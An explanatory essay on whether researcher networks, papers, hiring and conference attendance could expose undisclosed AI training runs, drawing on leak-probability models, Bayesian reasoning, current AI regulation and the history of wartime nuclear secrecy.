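# Can Scientific Publishing and Conference Networks Reveal Undisclosed AI Training Runs?

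## What an undisclosed training run is and what signs it leaves among researchers

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. For the largest models, it uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Companies commonly announce a model when they have something to release, which may be long after the run ended. An undisclosed run is a large training run that the people responsible have not told outsiders about.

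Some governments now have rules that depend on knowing about such runs, and several groups of scholars have worked out how states might police a treaty that limits them. Much of that work concerns chips, buildings and electricity. But a run also needs researchers, and researchers publish papers, change employers, meet at conferences and talk. These ties form a researcher network. Intelligence services watched physicists through such ties in the 1940s, and the question is whether an outsider could learn of a hidden AI run in the same way.

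### What a large run takes

A training run's size is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second. For a language model, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10²⁶ FLOP.

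Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has since set the threshold for a "frontier model" at more than 10²⁶ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At this rate, 30,000 H100s would need about 96 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. They would draw some 40 megawatts, including the rest of the servers and the cooling, and at two dollars per chip-hour the computing alone would cost nearly $140 million. These figures rest on round assumptions rather than any company's accounts, and fewer chips would be needed if they were newer. They are consistent with the estimate in the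 European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs tens of millions of euros.

The staff is harder to count. Some people collect and clean the data, and others write the training code or keep the cluster running through hardware failures. Chip suppliers, building contractors and whoever approved the money are also involved. Many of these people know early, so rumours can start before the run does. Developers have to set computing capacity aside in advance, which is why the European Commission, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), asks them to estimate a run's total compute before it starts.

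The end of a training run is not always clear. The Commission counts a model's life from its large pre-training run, the stage that builds general abilities, and treats the developer's later changes as work on the same model. New York's threshold also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training in which the model learns from scored attempts). A developer could therefore cross a legal threshold by further training a publicly known model. This would need no new team and perhaps no new building, and it should leave fewer signs than a new project.

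### Unannounced, unreported and covert runs

An unannounced run is one that a company lawfully keeps private for commercial reasons. Most undisclosed runs are presumably of this kind. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, argues that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them, and that some may never be released.

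An unreported run breaches a domestic duty to notify an authority. The clearest such duty is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can competently do a wide range of tasks) carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page (text as of July 2026). Notice can therefore be due before training ends. It must state the estimated FLOP to two significant figures and explain the estimate.

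According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to the journalist Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 29 August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says they covered safety, security, copyright and summaries of training data, and does not mention a suspected unreported run. The threshold may change. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page lists it as under review, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that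 observers expected tens of models to pass it within months.

The European duty to notify has a gap that could leave some training runs undisclosed. It applies to providers, meaning those who place a model on the EU market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before that point. The European Commission holds in its guidelines that internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the Union. On this reading, a company outside Europe that trains a very large model and keeps it for its own experiments probably has no duty to notify. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which could draw the line elsewhere.

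Unlike the European rules, the New York and California laws do not make silence about a particular run an offence in itself. From 1 January 2027, New York will forbid a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to develop a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, with a penalty of $1,000 a day. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the statement must list the company, its offices, its larger owners and its contact persons, but not its training runs. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amended law follows California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence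 Act. That act has applied since January 2026 and likewise relies on published safety frameworks and reports at release, without requiring notice of each run.

A company can also report a training run to an authority without the public knowing. Its notification goes to officials. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but not the notifications. Someone who hears of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP can't tell from that alone whether the company has reported it.

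A covert run is one that a state conceals or helps to conceal, either in breach of an international agreement or to mislead its rivals. No agreement in force limits the size of training runs. Wasil and colleagues, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, write about treaties that states might one day conclude. A covert run today could therefore only be meant to mislead rivals, and the state hiding it may well have made it legal at home.

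### Existence, size, place and capability

An outsider might learn that a run exists, how large it is, where it takes place, or what the resulting model can do. Evidence of one often doesn't reveal the others. An engineer who complains to a friend about night shifts on "the big run" reveals that it exists, but very little else. Someone who has tried an unreleased model can describe its abilities without knowing how many chips were used to train it.

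People can know where a data centre is without knowing about a training run inside it. Wasil and colleagues treat unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs as separate violations because inspectors inside a known data centre would probably still need chips that log their own activity to recognise a forbidden run. Inspectors can estimate roughly how much computing a building does from the electricity it receives, but the same electricity might serve a chatbot's customers or several modest runs rather than one large run.

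The size of a training run doesn't determine what the model can do, either. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability, and gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times its indicative level for a general-purpose model, that can only play chess or forecast the weather. Which clues are useful depends on the rule in question. The EU's threshold is based on size, whereas a treaty on data centres would be based on location. A rival government would probably care most about what the model can do.

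### The signs a researcher network could carry

Papers are the most public of these signs but among the slowest to appear. A reader may notice a method that is useful only at very large scale, a passing reference to an unnamed internal model, or an acknowledgement of a computing centre. However, research groups routinely study small models and extrapolate to larger ones, so a paper about very large training runs does not show that the group has carried one out.

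Publication silence is a drop in papers from a person, group or field that used to publish. Suppose four specialists in large-scale training, who each published several papers a year, join the same company and then publish nothing for eighteen months. A hidden project would explain the silence, but so would a new company rule that lawyers must clear every manuscript, which would also silence researchers doing ordinary work.

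Co-authorship shows who has worked with whom. An outsider can look for new ties, such as one between a university's language-model group and a military institute, and for changes in authors' listed affiliations. But these ties are often out of date. Two people may appear on a paper together because of an internship that ended a year before it was published.

Job moves and advertisements are more useful for spotting runs that haven't started. When people who know how to train very large models join one employer within a few months, that employer may be preparing a run. An advertisement for engineers with experience of clusters of 10,000 chips may even include the town. But a company that only wants to serve an existing model to more customers needs many of the same skills.

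At conferences, an outsider can see who speaks, who staffs the company's stand, and who has stopped coming after years of regular attendance. A researcher's absence is weak evidence of an undisclosed training run, since visa problems or a smaller travel budget could also explain it. The company's attendance doesn't rule out a run either, because it can send recruiters and student interns while the core team stays home.

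Private conversation reveals more about a project than anything in print. Colleagues who have moved to different companies remain friends, and one of them may let slip that she is unavailable until March, or that her team has suddenly lost its share of the chips to another project. Only people already in the network hear such remarks. They also have to allow for boasting and for repetition, because one remark passed on by ten people can look like ten separate reports.

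An insider may also deliberately tell a journalist, a regulator or a foreign government about a run. Such a report can reveal the run's existence, size, location and capability together, which hardly any other sign can do. However, an honest informant may misinterpret what she sees. An engineer who sees a vast run and no public notice of it may be looking at an ordinary unannounced run whose notification she has no reason to know about. Insiders' willingness to report depends partly on legal protection.

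In their work on treaty verification, Baker and colleagues count open-source information (publicly available material used as evidence, which would include papers, advertisements and conference programmes) among "less robust" supplements. They give a much larger role to whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence work, which they group as personnel-based verification. They think each of these three could in principle verify compliance on its own, but they rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear. For whistleblowers, it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

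### Two opposed expectations

One argument is that a large project cannot stay secret because the profession is small and its members change jobs often and talk to each other. The Commission wrote in 2024 that "a handful of companies" developed the models it presumes to carry systemic risk, so people with the relevant experience have few employers to choose from and many former colleagues at each. A run takes months and its preparation takes longer, and somebody leaves in that time. Wasil and colleagues list secrecy measures and keeping the organisation small as tactics for evading detection through whistleblowers, which is consistent with the idea that a secret is harder to keep when more people know it.

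Secrecy may already be normal at the frontier, in which case its signs mean little. Stix and colleagues describe strong commercial reasons for companies to keep advanced systems internal and tell outsiders less about them. If every leading developer restricts papers and requires confidentiality from its staff, a team would be silent with or without an undisclosed run. Stix and colleagues also expect companies to use their internal systems to automate the work of AI researchers. They discuss this in relation to competition, but it also weakens the argument that leaks are inevitable, because a project that needs fewer people has fewer who might talk.

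The two expectations conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns whether word gets out and the second concerns whether an outsider who hears it can tell what kind of run it refers to. Both could hold for private companies. Outsiders might learn of most big runs early through gossip and still be unable to tell lawful unannounced runs from unreported ones. State involvement changes the first expectation more than the second, since a state can require security clearances, impose criminal penalties for leaks, and keep researchers from moving abroad. How much these measures suppress talk, and for how long, depends above all on how many people must know about the project.

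## Models of how secrets leak and how suspicious signs should be weighed

The number of people who know about a hidden training run matters because any of them might expose it. A simple formula relates that number to the chance of exposure. Suppose that N people know, and that each has a chance p per year of exposing the run, deliberately or by accident. If that chance stays constant, the probability that one person has kept the secret for t years is exp(−pt), where exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. If the insiders act independently, the probability that all of them have kept it is the product of N such terms, or exp(−Npt). The chance of exposure is therefore:

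P(exposure) = 1 − exp(−Npt)

When Npt is small, the chance of exposure is almost equal to Npt, so doubling the staff has the same effect as doubling the time. The chance reaches one half when Npt is about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

Few projects have the same staff throughout, so N times t becomes the total number of years that insiders have spent knowing the secret. A project with 40 planners for six months, 150 people for the next six and 300 for a final year accumulates 395 insider-years. People who leave still know the secret, so they keep adding to the total. If a fifth of a 300-person team left each year and the company replaced them, 420 people would know the secret after two years.

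### Estimating p from three scandals

The formula is of little use without a value for p. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated one in order to test whether a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure could have stayed secret. He used three secrets that people inside the institutions concerned had brought to light:

- PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden exposed after about six years.
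- The Tuskegee experiment, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis for about 25 years.
- Misleading forensic testimony from the FBI's laboratory, which became public about six years after the bureau learned of the problem.

Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out. He then solved for p, the chance per person per year of a leak, taking 30,000 insiders for PRISM, 6,700 for Tuskegee and 500 for the FBI. PRISM and Tuskegee give about 4 in a million (4.09 and 4.20), and the FBI case gives 245 in a million. Grimes used the lowest figure in his main calculations to favour the conspirators.

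With that figure, a secret training run known to 300 people has about a 0.25 per cent chance of being exposed within two years. The FBI figure raises the chance to 14 per cent. For an even chance of exposure within one year, p would have to be about 0.23 per cent, more than 500 times Grimes's lowest estimate and about nine times his highest. The model can therefore support either expectation about secrecy, depending on the value of p, which nobody has measured for AI staff.

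Grimes's own formula differs slightly from the simple one. He calculates the probability that at least one of N people leaks in a year, 1 − (1 − p)^N, and uses it as the yearly rate of exposure. For small groups, the two formulas give nearly the same results. But a probability can't exceed one, so in his version even an unlimited number of conspirators would have a 37 per cent chance of keeping the secret through the first year. That limit explains why his largest imagined conspiracies all take between three and four years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure. For the 411,000 people he assigns to a faked moon landing, he calculates 3.7 years, compared with 1.8 under the simple formula. In his version, a secret shared by 300 people would have an even chance of exposure within a year if p were about 0.39 per cent.

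The paper also contained a mathematical error. Three days after publication, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's site, pointed out that Grimes had put a changing rate of exposure into an equation that holds only for a constant one. As a result, some of his curves showed the chance of past exposure falling over time, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the equation with one that adds up the rate over time, which is the insider-year method described above. His results for groups of constant size did not change.

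The small number of cases is harder to correct. Another commenter in the same discussion objected that three values, one of them over 50 times larger than the other two, could not support a general estimate. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. But a single case would give only a rough estimate of the leak rate, even if the number of insiders were known. Under the simple formula, exposure after six years is compatible, at 90 per cent confidence, with yearly rates that differ by a factor of nearly 60.

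*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022) identifies two further problems, which distort the estimate in opposite directions. Grimes could only study secrets that had come out, and if many others never do, his p is too high. He also counted an institution's whole staff as insiders, which makes p too low. Grimes acknowledges both problems and argues that the second outweighs the first. He may be right, but the size of the correction is unknown. If only 300 NSA employees had known about PRISM, for example, his method would give a p about a hundred times higher, and the chance of exposure for 300 people over two years would rise from 0.25 per cent to 22 per cent.

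A single value of p is also unlikely to suit all undisclosed runs. Engineers on an unannounced run have no wrongdoing to report, so leaks would come mainly from gossip, boasting and carelessness. Engineers on an unreported run have a reason to go to an authority if they know that the company has broken the law. Staff on a covert run may have a stronger reason to speak but also face prison if they do. Legal protection for informants would raise p much more easily for unreported runs than for covert ones.

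### When a leak exposes nothing

Grimes assumes that a single leak ends a secret. Hagen objects that this wasn't true even of Grimes's own examples. In 2006, Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The press reported it and Congress took an interest, but little followed. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also disclosed relevant information before Snowden did. Hagen attributes the different outcome of Snowden's leak to the proof he brought.

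The Tuskegee case is especially relevant to finding hidden projects by reading papers because it shows that information can be public for years without anyone in a position to act on it taking notice. Its researchers published their results in medical journals, as Hagen notes, so any doctor who looked could have found the evidence. Peter Buxtun, a Public Health Service employee, tried repeatedly to draw attention to the experiment before he succeeded in 1972. A group that included another employee, Bill Jenkins, sent an editorial to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, with no result.

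For an AI run, then, p should cover only leaks that reach someone who matters and who believes them. Suppose a regulator acts only after hearing from two insiders who have not spoken to each other. If the chance of at least one leak in a year is 50 per cent, the chance of at least two is only 15 per cent. A regulator that acted on one report would learn of more runs but also face more false alarms, meaning signs it mistakes for a hidden run.

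Secrecy may also need to last only a short time. Hagen takes up the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspiracies have achieved their purpose by the time anyone exposes them. A company with an unannounced run needs to keep quiet only until it launches the model, and a state that wants to surprise a rival only until the model is in use. If a project has an even chance of exposure over five years, the chance over nine months with the same staff is about 10 per cent, which might not deter a project that short.

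### Insiders who influence one another

The formula treats insiders as independent, but people on the same project share managers, pay and news. This makes exposure less likely than the average p implies. If ten projects each had 300 insiders and a p of 0.23 per cent, outsiders would expect to learn of five of them within a year. If nine of the projects instead had perfectly loyal staff and the tenth had a disaffected team with a p of 2.3 per cent, the average p would be the same, but outsiders would almost certainly learn of the tenth project and hear nothing of the others.

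Loyalty can also change for a whole team at once. Layoffs, a public scandal or a military contract that many engineers dislike could raise everyone's p in the same week, while the prosecution of one informant could lower it for years. Leaks should therefore come in clusters. One colleague's decision to speak may also encourage others, which makes a second leak more likely but doesn't make the first come sooner. A second leak helps a regulator or journalist who wants confirmation.

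### How many people know

The closest public proxy for N is the list of contributors that some AI developers publish with their models. OpenAI's list for GPT-4 has 85 core contributors and 287 people in total; Meta's for Llama 3 has 222 and 529; and Google's for Gemini has 712 and 1,254. These counts are approximate because they depend on how one treats people who appear under several headings. The table applies the simple formula to them, using Grimes's lowest and highest values of p.

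| People who know | Chance of exposure in two years, lowest p | Chance of exposure in two years, highest p | p needed for an even chance in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 (GPT-4, core) | 0.07% | 4% | 0.82% |
| 287 (GPT-4, all) | 0.23% | 13% | 0.24% |
| 222 (Llama 3, core) | 0.18% | 10% | 0.31% |
| 529 (Llama 3, all) | 0.43% | 23% | 0.13% |
| 712 (Gemini, core) | 0.58% | 29% | 0.10% |
| 1,254 (Gemini, all) | 1.0% | 46% | 0.06% |

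The largest team has about 15 times as many people as the smallest, while Grimes's highest estimate of p, the chance that a given person leaks in a year, is 60 times his lowest. That chance is therefore more uncertain than the size of the team.

Contributor lists can either understate or overstate N. They typically omit suppliers, contractors, finance staff and data-centre technicians, as well as the friends and partners of everyone involved. But they also include people who prepared a model for release, tested it with customers or wrote its documentation, most of whom a company would not need if it never meant to release the model. Some contributors may also have worked on one component without knowing how large the run was.

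A project can limit N by dividing its staff into compartments, each given only the information it needs for its own work. This can matter more than reducing the staff. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* gives the Manhattan Project a peak workforce of nearly 129,000, including administrators and construction workers. With Grimes's lowest p, that many insiders would have a 41 per cent chance of exposing the secret within a year. If only one in a hundred had known what the work was for, the chance would have been about 0.5 per cent.

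Compartments also make each leak less informative. Suppose a training run is split among three sealed groups of equal size, one each for the data, the chips and the training code, and an outsider needs information from at least two groups to recognise the run. If there is a 50 per cent chance that at least one group will leak in a year, the chance that two or more will leak is only 11 per cent.

Sealing off the groups may be difficult. RAND, a research organisation, notes that insights about training methods exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Engineers who train a large model also need to talk across groups when something fails, since a fault in the data can look like a fault in the hardware. But someone who learns a rival's new technique cannot tell from that alone whether the rival has used it on 100 chips or 100,000.

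Automation could shrink N further. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use their internal systems for AI research. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that leaders have always depended on other people to carry out their plans, and that advanced AI could replace those people with systems loyal to one person. Forethought is concerned with seizures of power, but a hidden training run also depends on human cooperation. If automation cut a team from 287 people to 60, the chance of exposure over two years would fall from 13 to 3 per cent at Grimes's highest value of p.

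AI doing more of the work would not necessarily cause this fall. If AI systems did half the research on a project, its managers could keep the same staff and attempt twice as much. The researchers who set the systems' tasks and check their results would still know about the run, as would the people who install and power the chips. A smaller team might also leak more per person, because each member would understand more of the project and could tell an outsider more about it.

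### What a suspicious sign is worth

The leak formula gives the probability that a secret comes out, if there is one. An outsider who sees a suspicious sign has the reverse problem of estimating how likely a secret is, given the sign. The outsider can estimate this with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence.

Suppose that 5 per cent of the organisations an analyst watches have a hidden training run, and that a certain sign, such as a sudden drop in papers, appears in 60 per cent of those organisations and 20 per cent of the rest. Among 1,000 organisations, 50 have a hidden run, and 30 of these show the sign. Another 190 of the remaining 950 also show it. The sign therefore appears in 220 organisations, of which 190 have no hidden run and 30, or about 14 per cent, do. That is nearly three times the original probability of 5 per cent.

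The same calculation is quicker with odds. The odds of a hidden run before the sign is seen are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the sign is if a hidden run exists than if none does. Here it is 60 divided by 20, or 3. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 3 to 19, again a probability of about 14 per cent.

Each further sign multiplies the odds again, provided that the signs are independent. This means that once we know whether there is a hidden run, seeing one sign doesn't make the others more or less likely. Two independent signs of this strength raise the probability to 32 per cent, three to 59 per cent and four to 81 per cent, so an analyst could in principle build a strong case from weak evidence alone.

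Signs from a researcher network are often not independent. Suppose a company introduces a strict confidentiality rule, and its researchers therefore publish less, give fewer talks and remove project names from their online profiles. Once the analyst has seen the drop in papers, the missing talks are likely whether or not a hidden run exists. If their probability is 85 per cent with a hidden run and 80 per cent without one, they raise the estimated probability of a hidden run only from 13.6 to 14.4 per cent. Treating the two signs as independent would have raised it to 32 per cent.

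A single rare sign can be stronger evidence than several common ones. If an insider supplied a convincing internal document in 10 per cent of hidden-run cases, and an equally convincing but false or misread document appeared in only 0.1 per cent of other cases, the likelihood ratio would be 100. One such document would then raise the probability of a hidden run from 5 to 84 per cent. However, a search that relied on documents alone would miss nine in ten hidden runs.

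The absence of leaks is also evidence, and its strength depends on p. If a hidden run had a 50 per cent chance of becoming known by now, hearing nothing should lower the analyst's estimate from 5 to 2.6 per cent. With Grimes's lowest p and 300 insiders over two years, hearing nothing should hardly change the estimate. People who say "someone would have talked" are therefore assuming a high p, at least for a group of this size.

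These percentages are illustrative. To measure the likelihood ratio, an analyst would have to compare how often the sign appeared in a set of organisations known to have had hidden runs and in another set known to have had none. No such sets exist for AI. Small errors in the rate for the second group have large effects. If the drop in papers occurred in 40 per cent of organisations without a hidden run, instead of 20, observing it would raise the probability of a hidden run from 5 per cent to only 7 per cent.

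Both the starting probability and the usefulness of a sign also depend on the kind of run. At a leading AI company, an unannounced run is already so likely that a drop in papers adds almost no information. The starting probability of an unreported run should be much lower, but a drop in papers does little to distinguish it from a lawful unannounced run, since the company would keep both from the public. The useful signs would be those connected with the breach itself, such as an instruction to keep compute records from the regulator. For a state's covert run, a sign is more informative if the people involved had previously published freely than if they already worked at a secretive military institute.

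### A model of covert projects

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, estimates how much computing a state could hide. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release in July.

In the model, China begins to divert chips one year before the agreement and does so competently, and the United States carries out its side of the plan equally well. On these assumptions, the scenario's supplement on covert projects puts the diverted share of the world's AI-relevant computing at 0.1 to 1.4 per cent at the start of the deal (80 per cent interval). The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project is smaller,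 with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

Even the smaller figure, 500,000 H100s, could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than six days at the speed assumed earlier, when 30,000 took about 96 days. A treaty could therefore account for more than 99 per cent of the world's chips and still leave enough for a run well above the size at which New York's law applies. The hidden project would still be far behind the open ones, so the scenario's designers think it would progress slowly.

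*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes how the two governments would find the rest. Most chips are in data centres too big to hide, and the governments would trace others through the sales records of chip designers and manufacturers. Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, puts the traceable share at 98.5 per cent and assumes that China hides the remaining 1.5 per cent. This hidden share is slightly above the upper end of the supplement's interval, so his case is pessimistic.

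Detection enters the model in two stages. The interval covers only what China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. There might well be ambiguous evidence, such as missing shipments, odd purchases or researchers who have changed jobs without explanation, and American analysts would have to weigh it as described above. The median of 1.5 million does not account for later detection, so it measures how much China could hide at the outset, not how long the project would survive.

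The group's members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario, and they say further research could considerably improve their estimates. In discussion after the release, one member thought it very likely that inspectors would eventually find a project of that size, though with less confidence than the scenario's later years reflect. By 2040, the scenario relies on better technology, including lie detectors and methods of checking AI systems without revealing private data.

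Evidence on chip smuggling suggests that the scale is at least plausible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 despite American export controls, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of them. The comparison is loose, because a treaty would give inspectors powers that export officials lack, and because smuggled chips may go to ordinary commercial users rather than secret projects. But the median estimate implies that more than half of the smuggled capacity does not appear in indictments or press investigations.

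A more basic disagreement is about how much computing power a dangerous project would need. In AI Futures Project's discussion thread, some readers of the scenario argued that researchers might find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, so a project with a small share of the world's chips could still be dangerous. The scenario proposes slowing the improvement of algorithms while letting computing power grow, because knowledge can spread to a hidden project and chips cannot. Another reader doubted that covert researchers could be stopped from rediscovering the same methods.

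If the designers are right that computing is the main constraint, the hidden project would have to stay secret for so long that exposure becomes a serious risk. *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's calculation that a project with 1.5 per cent of the world's computing would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability as AI systems improve their successors. Suppose that 500 people know about the project for ten years. The chance that one of them exposes it is 2 per cent with Grimes's lowest p and 71 per cent with his highest.

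## Historical cases: how secret nuclear and biological programmes came to light

Several governments have run secret projects much larger than that one, and at least one of them lasted longer. Historians can now compare what these projects were doing with what scientists abroad noticed at the time. In the most famous example, a young Soviet physicist concluded in 1942 from reading scientific journals that the United States was working on an atomic bomb.

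### How fission papers disappeared

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium atoms, a process physicists soon called fission. If each split released enough new neutrons, these could split more atoms in a chain reaction, which might power a reactor or a bomb. About a year later, a review article by Louis Turner of Princeton cited nearly 100 papers on the subject. With so many papers appearing, anyone who followed the field would notice if they suddenly stopped.

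Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, tried to stop publication of fission research before any government asked for it. Weart reconstructs the attempt from letters and telegrams in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). In March 1939, Szilard and his friends persuaded the fission group at Columbia University to delay its papers, then cabled Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, the only other group doing a similar experiment. They proposed that laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark exchange manuscripts privately. Physicists would still send papers to journals so that they kept credit for their discoveries, but the journals would delay publication.

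Leading British physicists agreed, but Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy in principle and doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement. A mistaken news release also suggested that an American group had announced his result first. In April his group published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments because they had read this paper, not because they had noticed a halt in publication, and those governments began the first official research programmes.

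Scientists stopped publishing on fission in stages. Those in Britain, France and Germany stopped after war broke out in September 1939, while Americans continued. In February 1940, Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors. Enrico Fermi, under pressure from a senior colleague, withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Turner delayed a paper that suggested a way to make plutonium. On 15 June, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists on the production of neptunium, the first step towards plutonium, and scientists as far away as Britain protested.

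By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already writing to journal editors. He proposed that a committee of physicists read all fission papers before publication, and within a few weeks it controlled what American journals printed on the subject. Weart dates Breit's initiative to around the beginning of June, but Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, dates the proposal to April. The committee still let harmless papers through, and it did not hide its existence. TIME reported during the war that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship", and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little non-secret research to print.

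A foreign reader could therefore see that American physicists were publishing less, but radar and other war work would have explained much of the decline. The censorship also protected results that a reader could not infer from the absence of papers. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many neutrons for use in a reactor. They turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's measurement of carbon's neutron absorption could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

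### Flyorov's letter to Stalin

In 1940, Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. By 1942 Flyorov was a lieutenant in the Soviet air force and had failed to persuade colleagues or officials to resume nuclear research. He then looked at recent foreign journals and concluded that the Americans had a secret nuclear project. In April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet one.

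Accounts differ on what Flyorov noticed. According to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, he noticed that new nuclear physics papers were absent from American journals. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, says more specifically that nobody was citing Flyorov's own discovery. The missing citations would be a much stronger sign, because he knew roughly what response to expect. War work could explain why physicists were publishing less in general, but fission researchers who were still free to publish would surely have wanted to check or dispute a result like his.

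Soviet spies had already reported far more than he could infer. In July 1941 the British government's MAUD committee concluded that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway dates the report's arrival in Moscow to October 1941, six months before Flyorov's letter. The source was almost certainly John Cairncross, a British spy for the Soviet Union. The Soviet leadership did nothing with the report. German armies were approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected the information from his British agents was too good to be genuine.

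Stalin also received intelligence about German research by another route. On 28 September 1942 he signed a directive, drafted by the physicist Abram Ioffe, to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. The project remained small. Its main laboratory had 100 staff in 1944, including support workers, according to Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*. Stalin made the bomb an urgent national priority only after Hiroshima.

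The dates show that the intelligence came before Flyorov noticed the silence. The popular version, repeated by the website Scientific Russia, reverses this order and has the intelligence confirming his suspicion. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, attribute the Kremlin's growing interest to the intelligence reports, and the review of Holloway's book leaves open whether Flyorov's letter would have made a difference by itself. Soviet interest in a bomb predated both the intelligence and the letter. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* urged military use of atomic energy in February 1941, largely on the basis of papers published abroad.

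Some evidence supports the other side. The bookseller Ptak quotes the physicist Herbert York's report of a conversation with Igor Golovin, a member of the Soviet project. Golovin called the lack of any American response to Flyorov's discovery "one of the foundations" of the Soviet belief in an American bomb. According to a summary accompanying a 1944 letter by Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, Soviet scientists and intelligence reports both prodded Stalin into action.

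The American physicists' silence probably supported what spies had already reported. It could have been particularly useful against Beria's doubts about the intelligence, since someone who forged a British report could not also have stopped American physicists from citing Flyorov. However, the Soviet system kept the two kinds of evidence apart. Officials consulted several scientists in 1942 without telling them about the intelligence. Kurchatov saw it that autumn but could not share it with his colleagues.

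### Why German physicists missed it

German physicists could have noticed the same gap in the literature. The best evidence about what they thought comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held ten of them in 1945 and recorded their conversations. Wellerstein finds that most of them reacted to the news of Hiroshima with disbelief. Hahn did remark that British and American journals had published nothing on uranium fission since January 1940. American papers in fact continued for several months after that, but he had noticed the gap, at least in hindsight.

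Some of the others had heard more specific hints from colleagues. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker remembered a 1940 letter from an acquaintance who was separating isotopes at General Electric. He thought little of the man's ability but took his job as a sign that the Americans were working on the problem. Werner Heisenberg had an informant in Switzerland who listened to physicists there and once reported that the Americans had built a new heavy-water plant. The Manhattan Project did build several. Both hints came through a network of researchers and were accurate, but nothing came of them.

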